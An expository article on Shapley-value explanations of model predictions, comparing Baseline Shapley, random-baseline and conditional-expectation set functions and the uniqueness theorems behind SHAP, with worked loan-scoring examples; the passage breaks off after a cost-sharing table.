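# Explaining model decisions with Shapley values: Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley and the SHAP package

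## The Shapley value and how it came to explain predictions

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Machine-learning researchers later used it to divide a single prediction among a model's inputs, so that a person can see which inputs pushed the prediction up or down, and by how much. Most people encounter this use through SHAP, either the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* or the Python library of the same name. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) objected that the Shapley value can be applied to a model in several ways, which give very different results. They proposed a version called Baseline Shapley, which they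 thought was justified by a proper theorem.

### The attribution problem

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model computes a score from facts about an applicant, called features, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. One applicant scores 0.70, against a reference score of 0.50 (say, the average over all applicants). An attribution gives each feature a number, perhaps +0.25 for income, −0.10 for debts and +0.05 for years in the job. These numbers add up to 0.20, the difference between the two scores. Finding such numbers is the attribution problem, and the input being explained, here the applicant's list of facts, is called the explicand.

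Some models make it easy to see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with a passenger from the Titanic, an adult woman travelling third class. The passengers' overall chance of survival was 32%, and a Naive Bayes model predicts 67% for her. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent once the outcome is fixed, so the logarithm of its equation is a sum with one term per feature. Her sex accounts for the rise, while travelling third class lowers her predicted chance and being an adult lowers it slightly. Most models can't be separated this way. In a deep network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of income may depend on the level of debt, so it is not obvious which of the two should get the credit.

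Attribution explains a single prediction, which is different from measuring how much a feature matters across a whole dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features each, to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model explained 35% of the variance, and one can ask how much of that 35% each feature is responsible for. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem the feature selection game. It divides the model's goodness of fit among the features, giving one number per feature for the entire dataset. Attribution instead divides the gap between one patient's predicted progression and a reference prediction. A feature with the same value for nearly everybody explains little of the variance, but it can account for much of this gap for the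 rare patient whose value differs.

The obvious way to attribute a single prediction, hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the output changes, fails when two features can substitute for each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of (1 OR 1), which equals 1. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so neither value gets any credit, although the result depends on the two together. Detecting this dependence requires looking at the output when several features are hidden at once, which the Shapley value takes into account.

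### Players, set functions and orderings

A cooperative game has a set of players, N, and a function v that assigns a number to every subset S of the players. The number v(S) is what the players in S could obtain by themselves. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, and researchers in model explanation usually call it the set function. By convention, the empty set has value v(∅) = 0.

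Suppose A alone can earn 10, B alone can earn 20, and together they earn 50. How should they divide the 50? Let them arrive one after the other and pay each the increase that their arrival brings, which is their marginal contribution. If A comes first, A gets 10 and B gets the remaining 40. If B comes first, B gets 20 and A gets 30. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so take the average:

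| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

If A is income, B is credit history and the amounts are points on a score, the table is an attribution. Hiding one feature at a time corresponds to paying each player as if they had arrived last. A would then get 30 and B would get 40, a total of 70 from a pot of 50. In the OR example, the same rule pays out nothing. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that these last-arrival contributions do not usually add up to the total in general. Averaging over orders fixes this because the payments within any single order always add up to the total.

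For any number of players the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{O}\bigl[v(P_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(O))\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all |N|! orderings O of the players, and P_i(O) is the set of players who come before i in the ordering O. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put it in words as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

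Many orderings place the same set of players ahead of i, and i's contribution is then the same in all of them. Grouping these orderings together gives the form that most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weight on S is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random ordering. Of the |N|! possible orderings, |S|! × (|N|−|S|−1)! have this property, because the members of S can be arranged before i in |S|! ways and everyone else can be arranged after i in (|N|−|S|−1)! ways.

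Rozemberczki and colleagues illustrate the weights with a three-player game. Alone, the players are worth 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together make 18, players 1 and 3 make 21, players 2 and 3 make 23, and all three make 25. Player 1 adds 7 to the empty set, 7 to player 2 alone, 7 to player 3 alone, and only 2 to the pair of them. The weights on these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so player 1's share is 32/6, or about 5.33. The other two receive 50/6 and 68/6, and the three shares add up to 25. The smallest and largest groups each carry the most weight because there are fewer groups of those sizes.

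### Four axioms

Averaging over orderings sounds fair, but so do other rules (equal shares, for one). Shapley's argument for his own was axiomatic. He wrote down properties that a fair division should have and proved that only one rule has them all. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N), the worth of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
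- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each.

(Serrano calls the last one additivity. Shapley's own list had three entries, and in the version that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives, the efficiency axiom does the work of the dummy axiom as well.)

Serrano's parliaments illustrate these. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law, and a group of parties is worth 1 if it can pass one and 0 if it cannot. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have a single seat. The one-seat parties are dummies, since adding one of them never turns a losing group into a winning one, so they receive zero. Any two of the other three parties can form a majority, so those three are interchangeable and receive a third each, even though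 one has 5 seats and the others have 46. A player's Shapley value depends on how much the player changes the worth of the groups it joins, so its size matters only if it affects those changes. The same is true of the size of a feature's value or coefficient.

The axioms determine the shares in the game of A and B without using orderings. The game is the sum of three simpler games. In the first, a group is worth 10 if it contains A and nothing otherwise, so B is a dummy and A receives the 10. In the second, a group is worth 20 if it contains B and nothing otherwise, so B receives the 20. In the third, a group is worth 20 only if it contains both, so by symmetry each receives 10. The three games add up to the original values of 10, 20 and 50, so by linearity the shares add too, giving 20 to A and 30 to B. Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the Shapley value in this way, treating every group of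 features as a possible interaction and dividing it equally among the group's members.

The axiomatic argument for the Shapley value relies heavily on linearity, the axiom that is hardest to justify as a fairness requirement. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple.

### From game theory to model explanation

Shapley presented the value in his doctoral dissertation and in the chapter *A Value for n-Person Games*, both from 1953. Economists and political scientists adopted it, and political scientists used it to measure power in voting bodies like the parliaments above. In 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied it to regression analysis, for cases where the predictors are so correlated that their coefficients are hard to interpret. Their method refits the regression on every subset of predictors and divides the goodness of fit among the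 predictors, so it measures the importance of each feature over a dataset.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to explaining single predictions. Their first version, from 2009, also retrained the classifier on every subset of features. In 2010 they kept one trained classifier and averaged its output over all the values that the missing features could take, treating those values as equally likely. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so they sampled orderings of the features at random instead of going through them all. Lundberg and Lee describe a further version, from 2014, as filling in the missing features from samples of the training data.

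In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) were concerned with the accountability of systems that make decisions about credit, insurance and policing when the people affected cannot find out why. Their framework covers more than attribution, but it includes a way of estimating Shapley values by sampling. Datta and colleagues found this method independently, and Lundberg and Lee consider it nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's.

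In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) presented an extension of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method called "expectation Shapley values", along with a small code library. A year later, they called the values SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and the library had become the SHAP package. In their 2017 paper, they claimed that six existing explanation methods, three of which had been presented without mention of Shapley, all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that within that form only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties.

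Sundararajan and Najmi, both at Google, circulated their reply in 2019 and published it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2020. They list nine lines of work that use the Shapley value or a close relative. Two of these measure importance over a dataset. The other seven address the attribution problem but give different results, so the theorem that the Shapley value is unique does little to settle which attribution method to use.

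### A model is not a set function

Several methods can apply the Shapley formula to the same model and disagree because the formula takes a set function as its input, and the model supplies only part of that function. For the ten features of the diabetes data, a set function has 1,024 values, one for each subset of the features. The model supplies one of them, the prediction for the patient with all ten features present. It can't supply the value for a patient with a blood pressure and an age but no body mass index, because most models, as Lundberg and Lee note, cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Methods differ in how they fill in the other 1,023 values. They may retrain the model without the missing features, average over values those features might have had, or substitute fixed values.

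Explaining a model also requires choosing a value for the empty set. In a game that value is zero, but a loan model with no information about the applicant presumably still has some output. The attributions then add up to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus that reference output. The 0.50 in the loan example was one such choice.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the problem using two functions: the model f, which people want to understand, and the set function v, whose value the Shapley formula divides among the features. Shapley's axioms apply to v. A feature that the model never uses is a dummy in f, but it may not be a dummy in v, depending on how v is constructed.

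In the OR example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a hidden value be 0 or 1 with equal probability. With both values hidden, the expected result is 3/4, and revealing either one raises it to 1. Whichever value comes first in the ordering therefore gets 1/4 and the other gets nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8. If a hidden value instead counts as 0, the result with both hidden is 0, whichever comes first gets the full 1, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Both calculations use the same function, input and formula, and the four axioms give no reason to prefer 1/8 to 1/2.

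## Deciding what an absent feature means

Most attribution methods based on the Shapley value handle absent features in the same way as the two OR calculations. They substitute other values for the absent features and run the same trained model. The output, or an average of several outputs, is the value of the set function. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several of these methods and found that their set functions differ only in the distribution the replacement values are drawn from.

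### A loan model with an unused postcode

Take a loan model with three features, each equal to 0 or 1. I is 1 if the applicant has a high income, E is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, and P is 1 if the applicant's postcode is in an expensive district. The score is

$$f(I,E,P) = 40\,I + 20\,I\,E$$

A high income is worth 40 points. A steady job adds another 20, but only for someone whose income is high. The model ignores the postcode. Among the bank's applicants, however, P always equals I, because everyone with a high income lives in an expensive district and nobody else does. Income and job are independent, and each is 1 half the time, so there are four equally common kinds of applicant:

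| I | E | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

The average score is 25. The explicand is the applicant (1, 1, 1), who scores 60.

### One baseline: BShap

Baseline Shapley, or BShap, uses a single reference input x′, called the baseline. Present features keep the explicand's values and absent features take the baseline's:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

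x_S contains the explicand's values for the features in S, and x′_{N∖S} contains the baseline's values for the rest. The model therefore runs on a mix of the two inputs.

Let the baseline be (0, 0, 0), an applicant with a low income, no steady job and a cheap postcode. With no features present, the score is 0. Income alone raises it to 40, a steady job alone leaves it at 0, and the two together raise it to 60. Income comes before the job in half of the orderings, where it adds 40, and after the job in the other half, where it adds 60, so its share is the average, 50. The job adds 20 when it comes after income and nothing when it comes before, so its share is 10. The postcode never changes the score, so its share is 0. The shares add up to 60, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

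One of the hybrids in this calculation is (1, 0, 0), a person with a high income and a cheap postcode. No such applicant exists, but the model can still produce a score for one, and BShap requires only that score. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note that this makes the BShap set function easy to compute exactly, with one run of the model per subset. The user only has to choose the baseline.

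### Many baselines: RBShap

Random Baseline Shapley, or RBShap, draws the baseline at random from a distribution D and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = E_{x'\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

D is usually a background sample of rows from the training data. Each draw is a whole row, so the absent features keep their relationships with one another.

There are two ways to do the calculation. One can average the outputs for every subset and then apply the Shapley formula, or compute BShap separately for each baseline and then average the attributions. Merrick and Taly prove that the answers are the same, which follows from the linearity axiom. The second way is easier to follow in the loan example:

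| Baseline (I, E, P) | Baseline's score | Share of I | Share of E | Share of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (RBShap) | 25 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

A feature gets no credit when the baseline has the same value for it, because swapping identical values doesn't change the hybrid. If the baseline is someone with a steady job and a low income, the applicant's income accounts for all 60 points of the difference. If the baseline is someone with a high income and no steady job, the applicant's job accounts for all 20 points. Averaged over the population, the credits for the two features add up to 35, which is the applicant's score of 60 minus the population's average of 25.

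### Matching the present features: CES

Conditional Expectation Shapley, or CES, takes the average output over inputs that agree with the explicand on the present features:

$$v(S) = E_{x'\sim D}\bigl[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose only the postcode is present. RBShap takes all four kinds of applicant and overwrites their postcodes with 1. The model ignores postcodes, so the scores are still 0, 0, 40 and 60, and the average is still 25. CES discards every applicant whose postcode isn't already 1. The two kinds that remain score 40 and 60, an average of 50. The CES average is higher because an expensive postcode implies a high income, even though the model doesn't use the postcode.

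The set functions for all eight subsets are:

| Features present | BShap from (0, 0, 0) | RBShap | CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| I | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| P | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| I, E | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| I, P | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E, P | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| I, E, P | 60 | 60 | 60 |

RBShap and CES disagree only where the postcode is present and income is absent. That is enough to change all three attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi give a procedure for computing CES from a dataset: go through the features in some order, delete the rows that disagree with the explicand on each new feature, and credit that feature with the change in the average output. Repeating this for the six possible orders gives:

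| Order | I adds | E adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, E, P | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| I, P, E | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| E, I, P | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| E, P, I | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| P, I, E | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| P, E, I | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Average (CES) | 13.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

Income and postcode carry the same information, so whichever is added first is given the credit and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the possible orders gives them 13.3 each. Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

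The job's share also rises, from 7.5 to 8.3, although having a steady job is unrelated to either income or postcode. The increase comes from the order P, E, I. In that order, the job adds 10 under CES, because the postcode already implies a high income, but only 5 under RBShap, because the income is still unknown.

### Drawing each feature separately

A fourth set function also averages over random baselines, but it builds each baseline one feature at a time. It might take an income from one row, a job from another and a postcode from a third. Each value then occurs as often as it does in the data, which statisticians call the feature's marginal distribution, but the features no longer have any relationship with one another. Sundararajan and Najmi write Π(D) for this product of marginals, so the set function is

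$$v(S) = E_{x'\sim \Pi(D)}\bigl[f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Datta, Sen and Zick used it in their 2016 work on quantitative input influence.

In the loan example, drawing each feature separately gives the same attributions as RBShap, which are 27.5, 7.5 and 0. Drawing the postcode separately breaks its link with income, but the model doesn't use the postcode, and the features it does use were already independent. The results differ when the model uses features that depend on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the function x₁·x₂, with two features that are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. RBShap draws whole rows, which are either (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the average output is 0.5. Drawing the features separately also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data, and the average falls to 0.25. The attributions for the explicand (1, 1), whose output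 is 1, must therefore add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws. By symmetry, each feature gets half of the total, which is 0.25 or 0.375.

Merrick and Taly apply the same function to a moving company that hires only men who are good at lifting. In their invented population, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the shares are:

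| Replacement values | Average output | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows (RBShap) | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Matching rows (CES) | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Each feature separately | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All values equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The last row uses Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 rule, which ignores how common each value is. Under the other rules, being male gets a small share because 90% of the applicants are male, so the feature does little to distinguish this applicant. Merrick and Taly computed all of these numbers exactly, so the difference between 0.050 and 0.375 comes entirely from the replacement values.

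### How the definitions are related

RBShap and CES coincide if the features are independent (Sundararajan and Najmi, Lemma 4.8). In that case, keeping only the rows that match the explicand on the present features doesn't change the distribution of the absent ones, so both methods average over the same replacement values. If postcodes in the loan example were assigned by coin toss, CES would give 25 for the postcode alone and 30 for the postcode and job together, the same values as RBShap, and the postcode's share would drop to 0. Because features are independent under Π(D) by construction, the lemma also means that Datta, Sen and Zick's method can be described as either CES or RBShap over Π(D).

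Independence is sufficient for the attributions to agree, but it isn't necessary. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two set functions yield different Shapley values whenever the features are dependent, but x₁·x₂ is a counterexample. Its features are highly dependent, and with only x₁ present, RBShap's set function gives 0.5 while CES's gives 1. But the two features are interchangeable, so both methods split the same total of 0.5 equally and give each feature 0.25.

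BShap is related to both methods. It is RBShap with a distribution that contains only one baseline, and Lemma 4.6 shows that it is also a limiting case of CES. The proof invents a distribution in which each feature, independently of the others, takes the explicand's value with a small probability ε and the baseline's value the rest of the time. Given that some features have the explicand's values, the others are then almost certain to have the baseline's, which is how BShap fills them in. For the loan applicant and the baseline (0, 0, 0), CES over this distribution gives

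$$\phi_I = 50 - 40\varepsilon - 10\varepsilon^2, \qquad \phi_E = 10 - 10\varepsilon^2, \qquad \phi_P = 0$$

If ε is 0.01, income gets about 49.6 and the job just under 10. As ε shrinks, the shares approach BShap's 50 and 10. But ε can't be exactly zero, because then there would be no high-income applicants to average over.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that any difference between BShap and CES on the training data is due to the choice of distribution. This doesn't mean that BShap approximates CES on real applicants. In the invented population, nearly everyone has a low income, and postcode is independent of income. On the bank's own applicants, CES gives 13.3, 8.3 and 13.3, while BShap gives 50, 10 and 0.

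### How Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP and then approximated it

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with one of these set functions and proposed to compute them with another. Write S for the present features, S̄ for the absent ones and z for an input. Their equations 9 to 12 then run as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= E[f(z)\mid z_S] && (9)\\
&= E_{z_{\bar S}\mid z_S}[f(z)] && (10)\\
&\approx E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)] && (11)\\
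&\approx f([z_S,\, E[z_{\bar S}]]) && (12)
\end{aligned}$$

Equations 9 and 10 are both CES, and equation 10 shows explicitly that the average is over the absent features given the present ones. Lundberg and Lee call the exact computation challenging and offer two optional assumptions to simplify it. Assuming that the features are independent gives equation 11, which is RBShap and averages over the absent features without conditioning on the present ones. Also assuming that the model is linear gives equation 12, which is BShap with each feature's average as the baseline.

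By Lemma 4.8, the step to equation 11 doesn't change the attributions if the features are independent. In the loan data they are not, and the definition gives the postcode 13.3 while the approximation gives it 0. Using more background rows doesn't remove this difference, because a larger sample brings the estimate closer to RBShap's 27.5, 7.5 and 0, which are wrong if the goal is to compute CES.

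The step to equation 12 introduces less error here. The average baseline is (½, ½, ½), an applicant with half a high income and half a steady job, and it also gives 27.5, 7.5 and 0. Using it works even though the model isn't linear, because the model is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, and the two features it multiplies together are independent. It fails for x₁·x₂ when the two features are always equal, because the output at the average baseline is 0.25 but the average output is 0.5.

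In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat equation 11 as an approximation to the conditional expectation. They considered equation 11 the correct definition and wanted to stop other researchers from trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

The name SHAP has been ambiguous ever since. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that remove features, lists SHAP under both conditional and marginal averaging, but lists Kernel SHAP, the estimation method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, only under marginal averaging. Merrick and Taly's results for the moving company list "SHAP" and "KernelSHAP" separately; these are the CES and RBShap lines, respectively, in the table above.

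### Marginal, interventional, observational, conditional

Other authors use different names for the same set functions:

| Set function | Other names |
|---|---|
| BShap | baseline Shapley values, single-reference Shapley values, B-SHAP |
| RBShap | marginal Shapley values, interventional Shapley values, RB-SHAP |
| CES | conditional Shapley values, observational Shapley values |
| Each feature drawn separately | product of marginals, joint-marginal |

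In "marginal Shapley values", "marginal" refers to the joint distribution of all the absent features, ignoring the present ones. The term could be misread as meaning that each feature is drawn separately from its own marginal distribution, which Merrick and Taly call "joint-marginal".

The terms "observational" and "interventional" come from the study of causation, which distinguishes seeing that something has a value from setting it to that value. A bank that sees an expensive postcode on an application can infer a high income, but a clerk who types an expensive postcode into the form does not change the income field. Janzing and colleagues show that RBShap corresponds to the clerk's action. They separate a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model and intervene only on the numbers, so the calculation requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

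"Conditional" doesn't always mean CES either. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call CES an "observational conditional expectation" and RBShap an "interventional conditional expectation". They list Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of the interventional version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Sundararajan and Najmi for the observational version, so the labels still confuse even specialists.

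"Interventional" also has a second meaning. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers interventions on the real features, whose effects can spread to other features before they reach the model. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) therefore treats marginal, conditional and interventional Shapley values as three separate quantities. To avoid the ambiguity, Chen and colleagues chose "marginal" for RBShap in their 2022 survey.

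In the loan example, the result of a real intervention depends on why income and postcode are correlated. If people with high incomes choose to live in expensive districts, moving an applicant to one leaves their income unchanged, and the attributions are 27.5, 7.5 and 0, the same as for RBShap. The bank's data would be identical if living in an expensive district led to a high income, but the move would then raise the applicant's income and therefore the score. The attributions would be 13.3, 8.3 and 13.3, the same as for CES.

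## What the uniqueness theorems guarantee

BShap, RBShap and CES assign 50, 27.5 and 13.3 points, respectively, to the same loan applicant's income. Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP with a uniqueness theorem, a proof that only one method has a certain list of desirable properties, and Sundararajan and Najmi defended BShap with another. Both theorems take something important as given, and later readers found gaps in both proofs.

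### Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model of its own. Every feature has a switch, z′ᵢ, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The explanation model adds up the credits of the features whose switches are on:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

A mapping, h_x, turns each pattern of switches into an input that the original model can score, so f(h_x(z′)) is the set function in different notation. For the loan applicant and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the BShap shares make the explanation model 50z′_I + 10z′_E. With every switch on, it gives 60, the applicant's actual score. With only income on, it gives 50, but the original model scores that hybrid at 40. No sum of separate credits can match the original model on every subset, because a steady job raises the score only alongside a high income.

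Lundberg and Lee require three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. When the explicand's own switches are on, the explanation model must equal the prediction. Missingness gives zero attribution to any feature the explicand lacks, so it has no effect when every feature has a value. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution must be at least as large too. For example, if the bank raises the bonus for a steady job from 20 points to 30, income adds 40 or 70 points instead of 40 or 60, and its BShap share rises from 50 to 55.

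According to Theorem 1, the Shapley value is the only additive explanation with all three properties. The proof builds on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. P. Young, who showed that consistency can replace both the dummy axiom and linearity. This is an advantage because linearity was the hardest axiom to justify.

Lundberg and Lee state the result "for a given simplified input mapping". This condition matters because a different mapping produces a different set function, which has its own Shapley value. The applicant's BShap, RBShap and CES attributions all have the three properties, each for its own mapping. Lundberg and Lee chose conditional expectations for a separate reason. They wanted to keep SHAP close to the earlier Shapley methods and also connect it with other methods, such as LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction.

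### Two objections

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem doesn't specify which set function to use, so people can cite it in support of any method that puts some set function into the Shapley formula. In their preprint, they wrote that this made the uniqueness result "meaningless", but they changed the word to "inapplicable" in the version published at ICML.

Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the axioms hold for the set function of CES, but object that they have no natural meaning there. A bank checking for a forbidden feature wants a guarantee that any feature the model ignores will get zero. The theorem doesn't provide one, since CES gives the postcode 13.3 points even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi are right that the theorem settles little, although Lundberg and Lee had stated the condition. Sarpong and Commey restate the theorem with a fixed set function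 among its assumptions, and note that the choice of set function remains open.

The second objection is that the theorem is false as written. Young's result had another axiom, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is the function x₁·x₂·x₃, with every feature equal to 1 in the explicand. If absent features count as 0, the Shapley value gives each feature a third. Now consider a method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with its marginal contribution in that one order. The product stays at 0 until x₃ arrives, so the attributions are 0, 0 and 1. (Sundararajan and Najmi actually let an absent feature be 1 with a small probability ε. The fixed order then gives ε² − ε³, ε − ε² and 1 − ε, which approach 0, 0 and 1 as ε shrinks.)

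This method has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. It is locally accurate because its attributions add up to the total, as they do in any single order. Missingness imposes no constraint here because the explicand has all three features. The method is consistent because the credit it gives a feature is one of the marginal contributions that consistency compares, so the credit can't fall if none of those contributions falls. It lacks only symmetry, since it treats three interchangeable features differently.

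In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher showed that any weighted average of the orderings also has the three properties. He traced the mistake to a line in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof, where they tacitly assume that feature names can't affect the explanation.

Fisher thinks unequal weights could be useful. In his invented example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The estimate starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.98. Learning about the fever raises it by 0.10 before the swab result is known, but only by 0.03 or 0.05 afterwards. The fever's average contribution over all six orders of learning the facts is about 0.07. In practice, people rarely take a swab before checking for a fever or a cough, and the fever contributes 0.10 in both orders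 that put the swab last. Someone deciding whether fever checks are worth doing might reasonably prefer the 0.10 figure.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a full proof of the corrected theorem. For a fixed mapping, the Shapley value is the only explanation with local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency. The correction doesn't change any SHAP values, because the Shapley formula already weights the orderings equally. But anyone citing the theorem must now defend symmetry as well, and can no longer infer, as Lundberg and Lee did, that every method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still lists only the original three properties.

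### The axioms for BShap

Sundararajan and Najmi apply the efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms to the model instead of the set function. For example, symmetry applies to two features if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline.

These four axioms determine the answer when features can only be present or absent, but not when features are continuous, because a method can then also use the model's outputs between the baseline and the explicand. Suppose a shop can build min(x₁, x₂) bicycles from x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels. The baseline is an empty stockroom, and the explicand is 1 frame and 2 pairs of wheels, which is enough for 1 bicycle. BShap adds all the frames at once and all the wheels at once, and averages over the two orders. Whichever is added second gets credit for the bicycle, so each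 gets ½ on average.

Integrated Gradients (IG) sums the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the explicand, so both stocks increase together. Frames are the scarcer part along the whole line, so IG attributes the full 1 to frames and 0 to wheels. IG, BShap and any weighted average of the two satisfy the four axioms, so infinitely many methods do.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds non-decreasing positivity to efficiency, linearity and dummy. This requirement forbids negative attributions when moving any feature towards its value in the explicand never lowers the output. For sufficiently smooth models, the methods that satisfy all four requirements are exactly the averages over paths from baseline to explicand on which no feature reverses direction. IG uses one straight path, while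 BShap averages over n! paths, each of which changes one feature at a time.

Sundararajan and Najmi add two axioms, which leave BShap as the only method that satisfies the full set. One of them, affine scale invariance (ASI), requires that a feature's units and zero point don't affect its attribution. Suppose a model adds 2 points per degree Celsius, the explicand is 30 °C and the baseline is 20 °C. BShap attributes 2 × 10 = 20 points to temperature. In Fahrenheit, the coefficient is 10/9 and the difference is 18 degrees, which also gives 20 points. Multiplying the coefficient by the raw temperature would instead give 60 points in Celsius and about 96 in Fahrenheit.

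Demand monotonicity applies when the model's output never falls as a feature increases. Increasing that feature in the explicand, with everything else fixed, must then not lower its attribution. IG violates this axiom. If the bicycle shop buys two more frames, it has 3 frames and 2 pairs of wheels and can build 2 bicycles. Wheels are now the scarcer part, so IG gives them all the credit, and the frames' attribution falls from 1 to 0 even though buying frames doubled the output. Under BShap, the frames' attribution rises from ½ to 1. (IG has its own uniqueness result, in which an axiom called proportionality replaces demand monotonicity.)

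### Turning attribution into cost-sharing

The proof that BShap is unique relies on earlier economics research on cost-sharing, where several people demand amounts of a service and have to divide the bill. In a cost-sharing problem, the baseline is zero, nobody's demand is negative and the cost never falls as demand rises. An attribution problem may break all three conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi's Theorem 4.1 reduces any attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems if the method satisfies linearity and ASI and the model's derivatives are bounded.

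Suppose a credit score is the applicant's income, in tens of thousands, multiplied by the years in their current job. The baseline applicant has an income of 3 and has been in the job for 1 year, so their score is 3. The explicand, the applicant whose score is being explained, has an income of 1 and has been in the job for 2 years, so their score is 2.

The first step is to measure each feature by its distance from the baseline, in the direction of the explicand. Let u be 3 minus income and let w be years minus 1. The baseline becomes (0, 0), the explicand becomes (2, 1) and the score becomes (3 − u)(1 + w). The attributions stay the same by ASI. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof has a small slip here. It reverses a feature's direction only when the explicand's value is negative, but it should do so whenever that value is below the baseline's, as it is for income in this example.

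The second step deals with the fact that the score falls as u rises, by as much as 2 points per unit. Adding 2u + 2w cancels the steepest fall, so the sum never decreases between the baseline and the explicand. The original score is this sum minus 2u + 2w, and both parts are valid cost functions. By linearity, the attributions for the score are the differences between the two sets of cost shares. Using BShap, these are:

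| Function | Income | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3 − u)(1 + w) + 2u + 2w | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2u + 2w | 4 | 2 | 6 |
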